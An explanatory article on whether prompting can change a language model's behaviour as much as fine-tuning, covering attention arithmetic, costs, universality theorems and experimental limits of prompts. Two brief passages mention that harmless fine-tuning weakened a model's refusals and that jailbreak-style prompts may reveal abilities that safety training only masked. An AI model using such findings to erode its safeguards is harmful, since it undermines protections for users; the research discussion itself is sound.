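# Can prompting change a language model's behaviour as much as fine-tuning?

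## What is the difference between prompting a model and fine-tuning it?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes in a passage, computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is, adds one of them to the end, and repeats. ChatGPT, coding assistants and customer-service chatbots on shopping sites all work this way. Most companies that use such models adapt one that another company has already trained. They do this either by prompting, which changes the text the model takes in, or by fine-tuning, which changes the model itself through further training.

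Prompting is quick and requires only the ability to write. Fine-tuning requires data, computing power and access to the model's weights. Engineers therefore want to know how far prompting can replace fine-tuning. The answer also matters to regulators and AI companies, because some of their rules treat a new prompt as a less serious change than new training.

### From context to next token

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000. The context is all the text in front of the model before it produces its next token, up to a maximum length. The weights are the numbers inside the model, typically billions of them. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. Context and weights together determine the probability of each possible next token y:

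p(y | context, weights)

Given the context "The capital of France is", a typical model will assign "Paris" a probability close to 1. Adding "Answer in Italian." in front moves much of that probability to "Parigi" without changing any of the model's weights. Training the model on thousands of Italian answers could also make "Parigi" the most likely answer, with no instruction in the context. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, split the context into a prompt P and the user's input X, so that the model computes the probability of a response Y given [P; X] and the weights θ. Prompting means searching for a better P while keeping θ fixed, whereas fine-tuning replaces θ with new weights θ′.

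Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that alternates two kinds of layer. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. An attention layer then moves information between positions in the text. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, set out the arithmetic. The layer multiplies the vector at position i by a weight matrix to get a query qᵢ, and multiplies the vector at every position j by two other matrices to get a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. A position whose key matches the query well receives a large share of the attention:

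Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵣ exp(qᵢ · kᵣ / √d)

output at position i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the length of the key vectors, and the shares Aᵢⱼ for a given i add up to 1. Next, an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately, multiplying its vector by further weight matrices with a simple non-linear step in between. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

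A prompt adds positions to these sums. Its tokens have their own keys and values and take some of the attention that would otherwise go to the rest of the text, but the matrices don't change. Fine-tuning changes the matrices, which affects how the model processes every later text. Petrov and colleagues also point out that a transformer has no built-in separation between the system prompt, the user's message and the model's own reply, which form one sequence of tokens. If a model gives its operator's instructions priority over a user's, it learned to do so in training.

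### Ways of changing the context

A retailer might need its customer-service assistant to answer questions about orders, deliveries and returns but refuse to give medical advice, even when a customer asks whether a supplement in the shop is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets.

The simplest tool is a system prompt, which is text that the developer or deployer places before every customer's messages. Two sentences would be enough to start, one describing the assistant's job and one telling it to refer medical questions to a doctor or pharmacist.

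The retailer could then add examples. A few-shot prompt contains a handful of them, such as a question about dosage followed by a polite refusal and a question about a late parcel followed by a useful answer. The model continues the pattern. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model picks up a task or a fact from the context with no change to its weights. Many-shot prompting does the same with hundreds or thousands of examples. Examples are useful when a boundary is hard to put into words, such as when the assistant is allowed to repeat what is on a vitamin bottle's label but not to recommend a dose.

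Retrieval fetches documents automatically and adds them to the context. When a customer asks about a supplement, software searches the retailer's files and inserts the product sheet, and perhaps the company's policy on health questions, before the model replies.

Instructions, examples and documents are all hard prompts, meaning they consist of real tokens. A soft prompt consists of vectors that need not correspond to any words. Lester and colleagues placed such vectors before the input and used ordinary training on labelled examples to adjust only the vectors. For the largest model, five vectors contained 20,480 numbers, compared with 11 billion weights in a separately fine-tuned copy. Prefix-tuning inserts trained vectors at every layer. Both methods use training, and soft prompts can outperform written ones, but neither method changes the model's weights. Petrov and colleagues ranked the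 methods by power. Every hard prompt has an exact equivalent as a soft prompt, and every soft prompt has one as a prefix, but the reverse is not always true, so ordinary prompting cannot do anything that prefix-tuning cannot.

### Ways of changing the weights

Developers first train a model on a vast amount of text, which produces a base model, and then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The retailer would normally start its own fine-tuning from this further-trained model.

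Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of inputs and desired outputs. The retailer would collect a few thousand customer messages, each with the reply that a good employee would send. For each pair, the training software computes the probability the model gives the desired reply, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. Direct preference optimization, a related method, trains on pairs of better and worse replies to the same message.

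Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores instead of the finished answers used in supervised training. The model writes several replies, a grader (a program, another model or a person) scores them, and the update makes high-scoring replies more likely. The retailer's grader might give a point for declining a medical question and take one away for declining a question about parcels. A score carries far less information than a written reply. *LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines, a company that sells model training as a service, estimates that a supervised example provides information in proportion to its length, while a reinforcement-learning attempt provides about one bit. When attempts run to thousands of tokens, reinforcement learning provides roughly a thousand times less information per token than supervised training.

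Both kinds of training can update every weight, which engineers call full fine-tuning, or only a small add-on. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps each original matrix W and learns a correction to it:

W′ = W + γBA

B is a tall, narrow matrix, A is a short, wide one, and γ is a constant. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million entries. A rank-16 correction, in which B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, needs only about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized supervised datasets but did worse once a dataset exceeded what the add-on could store. In reinforcement learning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Full fine-tuning would probably work no better than LoRA for a rule as simple as the retailer's.

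Engineers can also fine-tune a model to behave as if it had been given a particular prompt, a method called context distillation.

### Who can use each method, and what it costs

The methods differ in what they demand beforehand and in what they add to every request.

| Method | Who can use it | Cost in advance | Extra cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Developers and deployers | Writing and testing | Usually a few hundred tokens or more |
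| Few-shot and many-shot examples | Anyone, up to the maximum context length | Collecting examples | From hundreds of tokens to hundreds of thousands |
| Retrieval | Anyone with documents and search software | Building the document store | A search, plus the retrieved tokens |
| Soft prompt, prefix-tuning | Those who can run training on the model | Labelled examples and a training run | A few extra positions in the context |
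| Supervised fine-tuning | Holders of the weights, or customers of a provider that offers it | Labelled examples and a training run | None, or a higher rate per token |
| Reinforcement learning | As for supervised fine-tuning | A grader, many trial replies and a training run | None, or a higher rate per token |
| LoRA (a cheaper way to run either kind of training) | As for supervised fine-tuning | Far less hardware than full fine-tuning | Little: one server can hold many add-ons |

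OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, gives a standard rate of $8 per million input tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra. At that rate, a 300-token system prompt adds about a quarter of a cent to each request, and 500 examples of 200 tokens each add 80 cents. Providers offer caching, which stores the processing of the repeated start of a prompt. Excluding a charge for filling the cache, this cuts the rate to $0.40 per million tokens and the cost of the examples to 4 cents per request. A retailer with 10,000 requests a day would still pay $400 a day for the examples.

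Most of the cost of fine-tuning comes upfront. Suppose the retailer has 4,000 sample conversations of 500 tokens each, or 2 million tokens. At the rates in Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*, one pass of LoRA training over them costs $0.88 on Qwen3-8B, a small model with published weights, and $64 on Kimi-K3.1-Pro, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Collecting and checking the conversations would very likely cost more than the computing. After training, the examples no longer need to be in the context, although, as *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) points out, people still use a fine-tuned model through a prompt.

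Access is often a bigger obstacle than price. Almost anyone can prompt almost any model, but OpenAI stopped taking new customers for self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start training jobs from January 6, 2027. It lists training prices only for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which date from April 2025. Google Cloud offers supervised fine-tuning for some Gemini models, and anyone with the hardware or a training service can fine-tune models with published weights. So a company often has to choose between prompting one of the strongest models on the market and fine-tuning a weaker one. The weaker model, once fine-tuned, sometimes does better on a narrow task. According to *Tinker*, Thinking Machines' product page for its training service, the investment firm Bridgewater trained the open model Qwen3-235B to filter financial documents and reached 84.66% accuracy,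 against 78.2% for GPT-5.5, at one-fourteenth of the running cost. This is presumably one of the better results, since the company chose it to promote the service.

### Four meanings of "as much"

Whether prompting can change a model as much as fine-tuning depends on whether one measures reach, reliability, persistence or side effects. Reach is the range of behaviours a method can produce in a given model. Reliability is how often the behaviour appears across the inputs users send. Persistence is how long the behaviour lasts as a conversation gets longer, users try to override it, or engineers train the model further. Side effects are unintended changes in behaviour.

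The answers can differ because a claim about reach is true if even one prompt P that fits into the context makes the desired response probable, whereas reliability is how well a fixed P works on average over many user inputs X. Persistence is how well the same P works after more text has followed it or after θ has changed, and side effects are changes in the model's responses to inputs unrelated to the purpose of P. A prompt or a set of new weights can do well on any one of these and badly on the rest.

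*From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* describes prompting as a search within the set of behaviours a fixed model can reach, and fine-tuning as a change to that set. This difference hardly matters for the retailer, because today's chat models can already decline a medical question. The retailer wants to change what the model tends to do (its propensity), not what it is able to do. The difference matters more when a task calls for something the model does not do by default. The user then has to find out whether the model lacks the ability or whether a better prompt would bring it out, which researchers call elicitation.

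The retailer's real difficulty is reliability, and *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on a similar problem. Mistral-7B, a small model that is now several generations old, was supposed to perform certain text tasks, such as summarising, and refuse everything else. The researchers gave it a system prompt that listed the permitted tasks and prescribed the reply "I cannot answer that." They also fine-tuned the model with LoRA on examples of permitted and forbidden requests, keeping the system prompt in place. Compared with the prompt alone, fine-tuning raised the average refusal rate from 70% to 95% on the kinds of forbidden request that the training had covered, mathematics and program execution, but lowered it from 42% to 28% on kinds that the training had not covered. Results varied a good deal from task to task.

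Variety in the training data appears to be the reason. When Yunis and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the model had to refuse six kinds of text task and accept mathematics and programming, the fine-tuned model refused 52% of unfamiliar requests, compared with 28% for the model given only a prompt. *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on 8,019 examples of supportive refusals in five areas of psychological risk still generalised poorly outside those areas. A retailer that trained its assistant to refuse using only questions about drug dosages might well find that it still gives diet advice.

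A prompt affects the model only while it is in the context, whereas a fine-tune affects every conversation and customers can't delete it. But a prompt can outlast a fine-tune, because OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models together with their base models. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1, for example, will stop working on January 14, 2027. The retailer could paste its system prompt into the successor model the same day, though it would have to test the result again.

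Deleting a prompt restores the original model exactly, while fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for everything else. Thinking Machines cites an experiment in which MIT researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use software tools. Standard supervised fine-tuning lowered its average score on six tests of earlier abilities from 65.5% to 56.0%. A method that trains the model partly on its own responses kept the average at 65.4%, so the loss was avoidable in that case. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ordinary LoRA training on harmless material, including medical questions and answers, also weakened Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's refusal of harmful requests. Prompts have side effects too while they are in place. The system prompt that Yunis and colleagues wrote for the text tasks led Mistral-7B to refuse 10% of the requests it was supposed to accept, and fine-tuning reduced that to 1%.

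## Could a long enough prompt make a fixed model do anything?

Since 2023, several research groups have proved that some transformers with fixed weights can do almost any task if given the right prompt. The proofs show that such a prompt exists, but not how to find it, and none of them is about a language model trained on text. Other theorems establish limits on how much a prompt can store and how well it works at extreme lengths.

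The proofs treat a task as a function, meaning a rule that assigns an output to every input. Petrov (2025), in *Universal In-context Approximation*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, defines what it would take for prompts alone to cover a whole class of functions. There must be one set of weights θ such that, for every function f in the class and every margin of error ε above zero, some prompt P satisfies

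|model([P; X], θ) − f(X)| ≤ ε for all inputs X

The same weights must work for every function and every level of precision, so only the prompt can vary, and it may get longer as ε shrinks. But the definition requires only that such weights exist, so they don't have to be the weights of any model in use.

### Prompts that work as tables

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) gave the first proof of this kind. It uses soft prompts and covers Lipschitz functions, whose output changes at most a fixed number of times as fast as their input. The proof divides the possible inputs and outputs into a finite grid, which allows only finitely many functions. It numbers these functions and constructs a transformer that applies the one whose number is given in the prompt. With one input and one output between 0 and 1 and a grid spacing of 0.1, there are 10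 possible inputs and 10 possible outputs, which makes 10¹⁰ functions. With two numbers in and two out, there are 10²⁰⁰. Petrov objects that such a transformer has memorised every function in advance. A finer grid also needs a deeper transformer, so the weights are not really fixed.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, removed the dependence on precision. They proved that a single attention head (one unit of an attention layer), with weights chosen by hand, can approximate any continuous function on the surface of a sphere when given a suitable soft prefix. Each prefix vector marks a point on the sphere and carries the information needed to produce the right output there. An input close to one of these points best matches that vector's key and takes most of its output from that vector's value, while an input between several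 points gets a blend of their values. Greater precision requires more points, so the prefix gets longer, but the weights stay the same. For functions of whole sequences, the number of layers needed grows with the length of the sequence but not with the precision. The proof relies only on attention from the user's text to the prompt, so it doesn't need the prompt to redirect attention within the user's text, which a prefix cannot do in a single attention layer.

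The weights need not be designed at all, as Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, showed. Their transformer has one attention layer and random weights, with no training whatsoever. The proof rests on a standard statistical method, Nadaraya–Watson regression, which estimates a function at x by averaging its known values yᵢ at points xᵢ and giving nearby points more weight:

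estimate at x = Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

This closely resembles the attention formula, which also divides exponentials by their sum. Given the known points, Hsu and Lai solve linear equations for soft prompt vectors that make the random layer compute nearly this average. If the weights are drawn from a normal distribution, the equations have a solution with probability 1. The result holds for Hölder functions, which include Lipschitz functions.

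A random transformer has learned no facts or language, yet it can be universal in this sense. All the information about the task comes from the prompt, which is in effect a table of the function's values. The retailer's system prompt can be just two sentences because the model has already learned how to decline a medical question.

Tables also become very long when a task has many variables. For a Lipschitz function of d variables, Hsu and Lai prove an error bound that shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(2+d)), where n is the number of prompt vectors. Halving the bound takes a prompt 4 times as long for two variables and about 2,000 times as long for twenty.

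### Prompts that work as programs

A prompt can also contain a procedure. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (Nakada, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a soft prompt that encodes the weights of a second, "virtual" neural network, which a specially built seven-layer transformer runs on the user's input. The prompt stores each weight matrix in low-rank form, as LoRA does, using two vectors for each unit of rank. A virtual network with three layers of rank 10 therefore takes 2 × (10 + 10 + 10) = 60 vectors. The transformer computes the virtual network's layers one after another by generating new vectors.

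The error bound assumes much longer word vectors than ordinary models use. For functions of four variables with two continuous derivatives, it assumes at least 176,257 numbers per vector, compared with 4,096 in the largest model that Lester and colleagues tested.

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved a similar result for hard prompts. They built a transformer with a vocabulary of just 23 tokens and showed that prompting it is Turing-complete, meaning that for anything a computer program can compute, some prompt makes the transformer compute it, given enough time and memory. The prompt is a program for an imaginary machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. Its instructions move along a tape, write a digit, or jump to another instruction depending on the digit at the current position. The transformer carries out the program step by step and writes each step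 into its output, a form of chain of thought (intermediate text that a model produces before its answer). It uses this record to work out what is on the tapes. The prompt cannot be a table of answers, because it is finite and there are infinitely many possible inputs.

The record is essential because, as Qiu and colleagues note, a transformer that has to answer without intermediate steps cannot in general tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. With the record, a computation that takes t steps on a standard theoretical computer takes at most on the order of t log t tokens. That is efficient for a proof of this kind, but it assumes an unlimited context. In a model with a context of a million tokens, a program that needs ten million steps will not finish, whatever the prompt. The construction also uses "hardmax" attention, which gives all the attention to the best match, and arithmetic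 whose precision increases with the length of the computation. Real models use softmax, which gives some attention to every position.

| Result | Prompt | Transformer | What some prompt can make it do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Soft | Specially built, deeper for greater precision | Approximate any Lipschitz function |
| Petrov and colleagues | Soft, as a prefix | Specially built, same weights for any precision | Approximate any continuous function |
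| Nakada and colleagues | Soft | Specially built, seven layers | Run a neural network encoded in the prompt |
| Qiu and colleagues | Hard | Specially built, with hardmax attention | Run any computer program |
| Hsu and Lai | Soft | One attention layer, random and untrained | Approximate any Hölder function |

### Counting the prompts

The number of possible hard prompts of a given length limits how many behaviours they can produce. If the vocabulary has V tokens, there are Vⁿ different prompts of n tokens, so a model that always picks its most probable next token can show at most Vⁿ different behaviours in response to them.

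Petrov compares this with the number of conceivable behaviours in the smallest case, where the user enters one token and the model replies with one. With a vocabulary of V tokens, each of the V inputs can have any of V replies, so there are V^V ways to match inputs with replies. If V = 3, there are 27 ways, and a one-token prompt can select at most 3 of them. Selecting any of the 27 would take a prompt of at least three tokens, enough to list the reply to each input. This requirement quickly becomes impossible to meet. If users enter two tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about a billion possible inputs, so the prompt would need about a billion tokens to allow every combination of one-token replies.

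This count doesn't limit soft prompts, because a vector can take far more values than a token can. Petrov describes a transformer in which a single soft vector can select any of the V^V ways to assign a reply to each input, with one entry in the vector for each input's reply. There is some evidence from a trained model too. One-token prompts can yield at most 32,000 different completions from LLaMA-7B, one for each token in its vocabulary, but varying one soft vector produced at least 46,812 different ten-token completions. That is still a tiny fraction of the roughly 10⁴⁵ possible completions of that length.

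The same arithmetic gives a rough comparison with fine-tuning. A prompt of n tokens can hold at most n × log₂V bits, or about 17 million bits for a context of a million tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000. A LoRA with 10 million parameters of 16 bits each can hold 160 million bits, and the full weights of a 7-billion-parameter model can hold 112 billion at the same precision. So there are far more possible LoRAs of this size than prompts that fit in the context.

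These figures are only upper bounds, because many different prompts have the same effect, and so do many settings of the weights. A full context can also hold much more than a small LoRA, which at 131,000 parameters holds about 2 million bits. Most instructions need very little room. The retailer's 300-token system prompt holds at most 5,000 bits, which is plenty for a rule about medical questions. Capacity matters more when the behaviour consists of many unrelated facts or responses, because there is no short description for the model to expand.

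### What happens as prompts get longer

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) proved in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that lengthening the context cannot overcome the limits of prompting indefinitely, so capacity is not the only limit. They studied how many arbitrary input-output pairs a prompt can make a transformer reproduce. Their theorems hold for any standard softmax transformer and for both soft and hard prompts.

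The number of pairs can grow at most in proportion to the length of the prompt, so no compression beats a plain list of the pairs by more than a constant factor. Each transformer also has a cap on the number of pairs, which depends on its weights and on the maximum size of the vectors it receives. Beyond the cap, the share of possible outputs that prompts can produce falls exponentially as the number of pairs grows, however long the prompts are.

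The cap comes from the way attention averages the vectors in a prompt. When the prompt is very long, the output depends on the proportions of the different vectors rather than their number. Two prompts with nearly the same mixture lead to nearly the same output, and only a limited number of mixtures give noticeably different outputs from a given transformer. For a transformer with only one layer, Wang and colleagues had already found small datasets that no soft prompt of any length can make it memorise. They also showed that a soft prompt needs at least on the order of n trainable numbers to memorise n examples in such a model, while that many is always enough for LoRA.

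Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that prompts made of real tokens fail in different ways when they are very short and when they are very long.

The theorem rules out using a short prompt to dictate an arbitrary, much longer text that the model would otherwise be unlikely to produce. As the answer gets longer, the prompt receives a shrinking share of the attention, and its average effect on the probability of each token approaches zero. There are also fewer short prompts than long answers, so most long answers have no short prompt of their own. A short instruction such as "Answer in Italian" can still work, because it can determine the first few words, and the Italian text already in the context then keeps the rest in Italian.

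When a prompt is much longer than the question and answer, the question has little influence on the answer. Yu and colleagues call this the "prompt dominating answer phenomenon". Two questions of the same length that end in the same token, such as a question mark, then get nearly the same answer. If ten such questions have ten different correct answers, the model's typical probability of answering correctly is at most about one in ten.

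How long a prompt has to be for this to happen depends on the model, and it could be extremely long. Because attention uses exponentials, a position whose score is 10 points higher than the rest can outweigh about 22,000 of them. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a context of a million tokens is too long for today's models. In Nakada and colleagues' small experiment, replacing five short worked examples with five long ones raised the score of GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, on school mathematics problems from 92.5% to 94.5%. Long examples may also be better ones, so length may not be the cause.

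Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both failures, though Yu and colleagues prove this only for certain transformers and tasks. They also prove that for some sets of questions, no transformer of the kind they study can produce every possible set of answers to a required accuracy using hard prompts whose length stays within a fixed power of the answer's length. But if the answers have a maximum length, a transformer designed around the questions can give any set of answers with the right prompt.

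### How hard it is to find the right prompt

Even when a suitable hard prompt exists, finding it may be impractical. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens, far too many to try. Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether any prompt up to a given length brings a model's error below a given level is NP-complete, even if the prompt only has to work for a single question and answer. One can check a proposed prompt quickly, but there is probably no fast method of finding one in every case, since it would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Finding the best prompt is NP-hard, which means it is at least as difficult.

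This result concerns the worst case, and its proof uses transformers constructed to be difficult. It doesn't establish how hard the search is for an ordinary task on an ordinary model, where automatic methods often find good prompts. It also doesn't distinguish prompting from fine-tuning, because finding the best weights for even a tiny neural network is NP-hard too, as computer scientists have known since the late 1980s. Engineers train networks anyway and settle for good weights. The practical difference is that training can improve weights and soft prompts in small steps because they are continuous numbers, whereas tokens are discrete and can't be adjusted this way.

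A prompt that works on the examples used to find it may also fail on new ones. Yu and colleagues prove that the number of examples has to grow in proportion to the prompt's length to rule this out for every model and every kind of data. Suppose the retailer's software searches all possible prompts of up to 300 tokens, with a vocabulary of 100,000, and the retailer wants 95% confidence that the success rate on the examples is within 10 percentage points of the true one. Their formula, which is very cautious, requires about 2.8 million examples. If the retailer instead tests the chosen prompt on new examples, a standard statistical bound shows that fewer than 200 randomly chosen customer messages would give the same assurance, because the test no longer has to cover every prompt the search might have picked.

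### Why the theorems do not contradict each other

Qiu and colleagues prove that hard prompts can make a transformer compute anything, while Yu and colleagues prove that hard prompts are incomplete. They reach these seemingly incompatible results under different assumptions. Qiu and colleagues choose the transformer themselves and give it hardmax attention, so it can pick out a single token from a prompt of any length. Yu and colleagues study transformers with softmax attention, which makes the question harder to distinguish as the prompt grows. Qiu and colleagues also let the model write as many intermediate steps as it needs, while Yu and colleagues count every output token as part of the answer.

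The cap that Meyer and colleagues found holds for vectors up to a fixed size, which is why it only seems to conflict with the proofs for soft prompts, in which a longer prompt always gives more precision. In Hsu and Lai's construction, the vectors have to get larger as the prompt gets longer, and Petrov's proof depends on scaling vectors up without limit. Petrov acknowledges that the normalisation steps in real models, which rescale vectors as they pass through, interfere with this scaling. Nakada and colleagues avoid the problem by using an attention layer that adds up contributions without dividing by the total, so extra prompt positions don't dilute the others.

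The existence proofs are therefore best taken as evidence about transformers in general. They show that fixing a model's weights does not by itself limit the model to a fixed set of tasks. Petrov at first expected to prove the opposite and looked for two functions that no single transformer could produce under different prompts, but concluded that prompting was far more powerful than expected.

The theorems don't settle whether a long enough prompt could make a particular trained model do anything. Petrov leaves two questions unanswered, whether ordinary training can produce a universal model and whether models trained on large amounts of internet text are already universal. In their survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?*, Abbasi and Hooshmand (2025) likewise point out that proving a solution exists usually doesn't show whether training would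 find it. Training rewards a language model for predicting text, which doesn't obviously require it to become an interpreter for arbitrary programs or tables of numbers. It may well learn to follow some kinds of prompt very precisely and others hardly at all.

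## What can changing the weights do that prompting a trained model cannot?

Fine-tuning can teach a small transformer a new way of relating the parts of its input, while a prompt can only select or combine ways that the model learned in training. Petrov and colleagues proved a version of this for a single attention layer and saw the same pattern in experiments with small models. Their result doesn't contradict the universality theorems, which concern specially built or random transformers rather than ones trained on a particular set of tasks. It is much less clear whether the limit on prompting holds for today's large models, partly because they were trained on so much text that few tasks are certain to be new to them.

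### What a prompt does to one attention layer

Suppose an attention layer is processing the word "it" in a customer's message, "The parcel was late, so I returned it". Suppose also that exp(q · k / √d), which measures how well a key matches the query, is 6 for "parcel" and 2 for "late", and ignore the other words. "Parcel" then gets 6/8 of the attention, or 75%, and "late" gets 25%. Adding a prefix vector with a value of 8 in front of the message raises the total to 16, so the prefix gets 50%, "parcel" gets 37.5% and "late" gets 12.5%. Both words lose half their share, but "parcel" still gets three times as much attention as "late".

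This happens with any prefix, because it adds a term to the denominator of the attention formula and leaves the numerators alone. If aᵢ is the share of attention that the prefix takes at position i, then

A′ᵢⱼ = (1 − aᵢ) Aᵢⱼ

output′ᵢ = aᵢ (W_V s) + (1 − aᵢ) tᵢ

Here s is the prefix vector, W_V is the matrix that computes values, and tᵢ is what the layer would have produced without the prefix. The vector W_V s is the same whatever the customer writes. The message changes the prefix's contribution only through aᵢ, which sets how far the output moves towards that fixed vector.

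Fine-tuning changes the matrices that produce queries and keys, so it can reverse the ranking and make "it" attend mostly to "late". It can also change W_V, and so change what each word contributes.

A longer prefix can pull the output towards a mixture of several fixed vectors, and in principle the mixture can differ from one input to the next. But in the prefixes that Petrov and colleagues trained, attention was split among the vectors in nearly the same way for every input. Wang and colleagues used a similar constraint to construct their dataset that no soft prompt can fit. Two of its examples share a token, and at that token a prefix pulls both outputs in the same direction, even if the correct answers lie in opposite directions.

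The derivation assumes that the prompt comes before the user's text. In a chat model each position can attend only to earlier ones, so the model processes a system prompt at the start in the same way whatever follows it. The model's processing of an instruction placed after a document can depend on the document, because the instruction's tokens attend to it. Petrov and colleagues leave open whether such prompts are more powerful. In *On the Role of Attention in Prompt-tuning*, Oymak, Rawat and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer model in which a trained prompt vector does attend to the input. When each input mixes a few relevant tokens with many irrelevant ones, training can produce a prompt that picks out the relevant ones, and such a prompt provably does better than an ordinary self-attention layer. But they also trained the part of the model that uses the prompt's output, which an ordinary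 user cannot do.

### Sorting numbers

Petrov and colleagues tested their account on a transformer with one layer and one attention head. They trained it on random sequences of ten digits from 0 to 7, each followed by the same digits in ascending order, until it sorted 91% of new sequences without a mistake. When they then tried to make it sort in descending order, full fine-tuning reached 85% and a trained prefix reached 0%.

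The attention patterns show why the prefix could not teach the model to sort in descending order. The original model attends to the smallest digits first. Fine-tuning reversed this order, while the prefix left it unchanged and only shifted the layer's output. The prefix still affected the model's behaviour, because the model could no longer sort correctly in ascending order while it was in place.

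Prefixes worked well when the model already had the skill. The researchers trained a one-layer model with four heads on equal proportions of four tasks: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit and adding two to each digit. Nothing in the input indicated which task to perform, so the model did each about a quarter of the time. A prefix could make it perform any one of the four with at least 90% accuracy. The heads had specialised during training, and the attention layer probably computed several answers in parallel. The prefix shifted that layer's output enough for the following MLP layer to select the answer for the chosen task.

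They also tested a deeper, 40-layer model on two tasks it had never seen. The first was to sort the digits in ascending order and then add one to each, which combines two skills from training. A prefix of ten vectors reached 93%. The second was to replace each digit with the number of times it occurs, so that 3, 5, 3 becomes 2, 1, 2. A prefix reached 1%. A transformer needs only two layers with two heads to solve this task exactly, but the model had never had to look for matching digits or count them.

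In a four-layer model, a rank-1 LoRA reached 92% on the counting task, while a prefix with the same number of trainable parameters reached 0%, so the prefix's small size does not explain its failure. This is the study's clearest evidence of a difference between the two methods, because only the location of the trainable parameters changed.

Petrov and colleagues conclude from these results that prompts elicit skills but do not teach them. "Skill" here means an operation, such as comparing every digit with every other. They claim that a prompt cannot supply a new operation if the weights contain nothing that performs it. A prompt can still supply a new fact, such as the retailer's returns policy, and a model that can read will use it.

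Some researchers argue that if prompts cannot create skills, then a prompt that gets a model to help with something harmful shows that the ability was still in the weights and that safety training had masked it. This argument is plausible for abilities such as writing malicious code, but weaker when the prompt itself contains the dangerous information, for instance in an attached document.

### A prompt as evidence about the task

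Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach similar limits without looking at attention at all. A model in training sees text from many different sources, and usually nothing labels the source. To predict well, it has to work out from the text so far what kind of text it is reading. The predictor with the lowest average error does this by Bayes' rule. It considers every task τ that occurred in training and gives each one a weight:

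p(next token | context) = Σ_τ p(next token | τ, context) × p(τ | context)

p(τ | context) ∝ p(context | τ) × p(τ)

The last term, p(τ), is the prior, which reflects how common the task was in training. A prompt is evidence that raises the weight of the tasks that fit it and lowers the weight of the others. Unlike fine-tuning, it cannot change the prior or add a task to the list.

Prompting therefore works for any single task with a prior probability above zero, because a long enough sequence of ordinary tokens will make every alternative improbable. Genewein and colleagues identify two cases in which prompting may fail. In the first, the target is a mixture of several tasks, and the model should stay undecided between them until it has seen more data. In the second, the task is substantially new, requiring behaviour unlike that of any predictor in the training mixture.

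The first limit is easy to calculate for coin tosses. Suppose an ideal predictor has been trained on sequences from coins with every possible bias, all equally likely. After seeing h heads in n tosses, it assigns a probability of (1 + h)/(2 + n) to heads on the next toss. We can adapt it to a coin that lands heads 20% of the time by prompting it with 100 tosses, 20 of them heads. It then assigns heads a probability of 21/102, or about 0.21, which is very close to the true value of 0.2.

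Suppose instead that the coin is one of two, with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, and that each is equally likely. Every head makes the 0.8 coin four times as likely relative to the other, and every tail makes it four times less likely. After 8 heads in 10 tosses the odds are 4⁶ to 1, or 4,096 to 1, in favour of the 0.8 coin, so the right prediction is about 0.80. No prompt gets the predictor to behave this way:

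| Prompt | Prediction after 8 heads in 10 | Prediction after 2 heads in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer for the two coins | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| None | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 20 heads in 40 tosses | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 20 heads in 100 tosses | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 80 heads in 100 tosses | 0.79 | 0.74 |

The balanced prompt matches the equal numbers of heads and tails that the two coins produce on average, but the predictor treats it as evidence for a fair coin and so responds more slowly to the tosses that follow. A lopsided prompt shifts its predictions towards one coin and makes them badly wrong if the coin is the other one. With a prompt of m tosses, the two predictions in a row of the table differ by 6/(12 + m). The right answers differ by 0.6, which no prompt can achieve because m would have to be −2.

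Genewein and colleagues ran the experiment on real networks, a transformer with one attention layer and an LSTM (an older type of network that reads a sequence step by step). For the single coin with a bias of 0.2, a soft prompt of six vectors made both networks predict as well as is theoretically possible. None of the 64 possible prompts of six actual tosses achieved this, because six tosses leave much doubt about the coin's bias.

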